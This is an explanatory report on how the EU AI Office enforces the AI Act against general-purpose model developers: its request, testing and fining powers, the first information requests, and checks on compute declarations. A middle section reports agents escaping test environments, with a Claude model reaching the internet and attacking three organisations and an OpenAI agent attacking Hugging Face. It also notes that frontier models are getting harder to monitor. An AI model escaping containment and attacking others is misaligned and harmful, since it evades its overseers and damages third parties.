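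The AI Act allows the European Commission to request information (Article 91), test models (Article 92), request changes to a model or its withdrawal (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The AI Office does most of this work on the Commission's behalf.

| Power | When the Commission may use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents or other information | When it needs them to assess whether the company complies |
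| Test the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk; the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| Require a company to fix its documentation, training summary or copyright policy | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Require safety measures | When a test has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
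| Restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the company intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or access, gave misleading answers, or ignored a required measure |

The Act calls most of these demands "requests", but a company that refuses one risks a fine. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a €20 billion turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

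The Commission has to test a model before it can require a company to add safeguards. The Act sets no such condition for ordering a company to withdraw the model, so on a literal reading the harsher measure is easier to impose. Officials would probably use the threat of withdrawal to get a company to offer safeguards itself. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the matter.

### From dialogue to fines

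The European Commission says it will turn first to informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office began holding such talks with developers in 2025. It can now ask the same questions formally, test the model if the answers are inadequate, require changes, and eventually impose a fine.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the European Commission needs to open formal proceedings only if it is considering a fine. It can request information, test a model and require measures without opening proceedings. In an emergency, it can also block a model's sale before opening them if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage.

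A company facing a fine first receives the Commission's preliminary findings. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, on condition that they don't pass on other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

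Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, so the Commission can't yet enforce these duties for that model. The delay gives companies time to reconstruct old records. It probably does the public little harm, because many of those models will be out of use by the 2027 deadline.

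### Testing a model without the company's permission

The Commission can demand at least as much access as Anthropic gives METR, whether or not the developer agrees. The implementing regulation lists source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the test.

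The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This protects the testers' privacy and the test itself, because a company that could read the questions might train its next model on them.

Outside experts can carry out these tests for the Commission. When the Commission assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or management, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced evaluators, both have arrangements with leading developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but a company that disliked an expert could raise such ties with the Commission. The Commission may therefore have to choose between experienced evaluators and those with fewer ties to the industry, at least until more evaluators exist.

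The AI Office doesn't seem to have used its testing power on OpenAI or Anthropic so far. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

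Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the number as more than 30, without separating security requests from copyright ones. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. She did not say how many developers or which ones.

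The safety questions concerned:

- how the developer protects its models from theft, whether by people or by an AI system
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. The requests may have had some effect, since the AI Accountability Lab's count of summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. But new models also came out in those months, and the Lab may have found documents it had missed earlier.

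A company has a legal duty to answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Did signing the Code help?

During the first year, signing the Code of Practice gave companies some protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a signatory didn't fully carry out its commitments immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

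In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission had also warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests, since the AI Office would know less about how they complied. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received requests in August, so we can't tell whether this happened. Virkkunen said some developers were left out because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Signing makes such dialogue easier, but presumably isn't required for it.

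Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from scrutiny once something has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code, and both received questions about their safety incidents within months. Signing may still help them later, because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### Questions about escaped agents

In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

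In October, the Commission sent formal questions about the incidents, according to Stanciuc. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the demand on 12 October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a later news story about a request for "additional information". That story may describe a second round of questions in November or give a fuller account of the first.

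The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already published a good deal about the attacks. The AI Office sent its questions after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Ordinary readers who found the disclosures insufficient could have complained, but they could not have required the companies to answer.

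Both companies have replied, and the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Neither reply appears to be public. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January.

The public may have to wait much longer to learn what the companies said. The Commission is not allowed to release business secrets or other confidential information obtained for such proceedings, although it could publish an edited version of a final decision. The public has so far learned more from California's lawsuit, because the complaint includes the number of incidents that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators. The Commission asked for the same kind of number, but the public doesn't know what answer it received.

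### Does the Act cover a laboratory's own tests?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Because both attacks happened during tests, the companies' best argument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

The Commission could answer that developers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was written with planned trials in mind and fits poorly with an agent that escapes from a closed environment.

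Whether the Act applied may depend largely on which models were involved. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its developer owed safety duties for it, whatever else the company was doing with it. It is harder to argue that those duties covered a model no customer had yet used. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, which weakens the argument that the Act is irrelevant. But a cautious lawyer might have advised notifying the EU even if the Act didn't apply, and the notification isn't an admission that it did.

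If the exemption covers both attacks, EU law has a serious gap, because a model can do harm before its developer sells it. California's SB 53 avoids this gap by covering internal use as well.

### Scientists, companies and complaints

Outsiders can influence what the AI Office investigates. On 1 June the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an advisory forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members of both serve for two years. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

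The panel has the stronger role. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the rule. After an alert, the Commission may investigate but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

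Heron, the imaginary complaints model, is below the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. If members of the panel suspected that Heron was as capable as the most advanced models, they could send an alert, and the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk. California has no such procedure for models below its threshold. Even in Europe, a small model that was good only at designing toxins might not be designated, because designation depends on a comparison with the most advanced models.

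The advisory forum advises but does not investigate. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and that members discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for advice.

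Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain that its developer has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A bank that uses Heron could complain if Norrby, its developer, refused to supply the required documentation. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint, it would have to hear the bank before closing them. People who work with a developer can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

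A model's training summary is supposed to help people such as illustrators, but an illustrator who finds it too vague can't use the AI Office's complaint channel for models, which is open only to businesses that build on them. The Office's general complaint tool is for AI systems that it supervises.

### A study of who is responsible

Researchers can also affect enforcement by interpreting the Code's short provisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, does this for Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, which covers who inside a company must manage systemic risk.

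The Code divides the work of managing risk into four responsibilities. Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, a natural task for a board committee. Risk ownership means managing a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. Risk support and monitoring means helping the people who manage the risks and checking their work. Risk assurance means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate, as an internal auditor does. A company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

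The study interprets the Code as a court might, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of each rule, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

The checklist isn't binding, but it could help officials ask much more precise questions. Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how responsibilities are divided. If Norrby wrote only that "leadership oversees safety", an official could ask who owns the risk of chemical misuse and who checks that person's work. The same questions would be useful after an escape like OpenAI's. A chart of responsibilities would identify who should have been watching the agents, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was.

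### Can officials check what companies declare?

Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter urging the European Council, which brings together the leaders of EU countries, to back full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asks the Commission to follow up its requests with the remaining enforcement steps where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

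Its main criticism is that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including computing power figures and evaluation results.

Some checks are easy. Norrby declares that it trained Heron with 1.4 × 10^24 operations, on 1,000 H100 chips over 42 days, or about 3.6 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision:

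1,000 × (3.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 operations

The declared figure is about 40% of this maximum, which is a normal rate because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The two declarations are consistent, but both come from Norrby. If Norrby had actually used 10,000 chips for the same time at the same rate, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold for systemic risk. An official would need invoices or electricity records to check how many chips it used.

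The Commission could require Norrby to hand over its invoices, but Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't let it question the company that supplied the chips. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission question third parties and inspect a company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act grant neither power, which supports the letter's argument.

The law makes test results easier to verify, because it lets the Commission obtain the model and run the test again, but finding enough people who can do this well is difficult. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strong enforcement, so its estimate isn't neutral. However, officials have sent questions to more than 30 companies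 and must also read the answers, and a model may be out of date before they finish.

### Burdens and late releases

Companies worry about cost and uncertainty. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested, and that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. A developer that has kept the documents the Act requires should find most of the answers in its files. The worry about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because companies have to answer questions about laboratory tests before anyone has settled whether the Act covers such tests.

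Another worry is that companies will release models later in Europe, or not at all. The Commission said that one purpose of its first-year cooperation with signatories was to let models reach the EU market without delay.

However, companies were already delaying or withholding releases in the EU before these duties applied. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but not in Europe until the end of February 2025.

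Britain is a useful comparison because it has kept most of the EU's data protection law but has no equivalent of the AI Act. OpenAI delayed Sora there too, so the AI Act alone can't explain that delay. Bard reached Britain on time, but it came out before the AI Act was law. To measure the Act's effect, a researcher could compare how long new models took to reach the EU and Britain before and after August 2025. If the wait grew only in the EU, the Act would be a likely cause.

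Even then, the harm from a delay would depend on how the company used the time. Waiting for lawyers to fill in a form only deprives Europeans of a useful product, but time spent finding and closing a way for the company's agents to escape serves part of the law's purpose.
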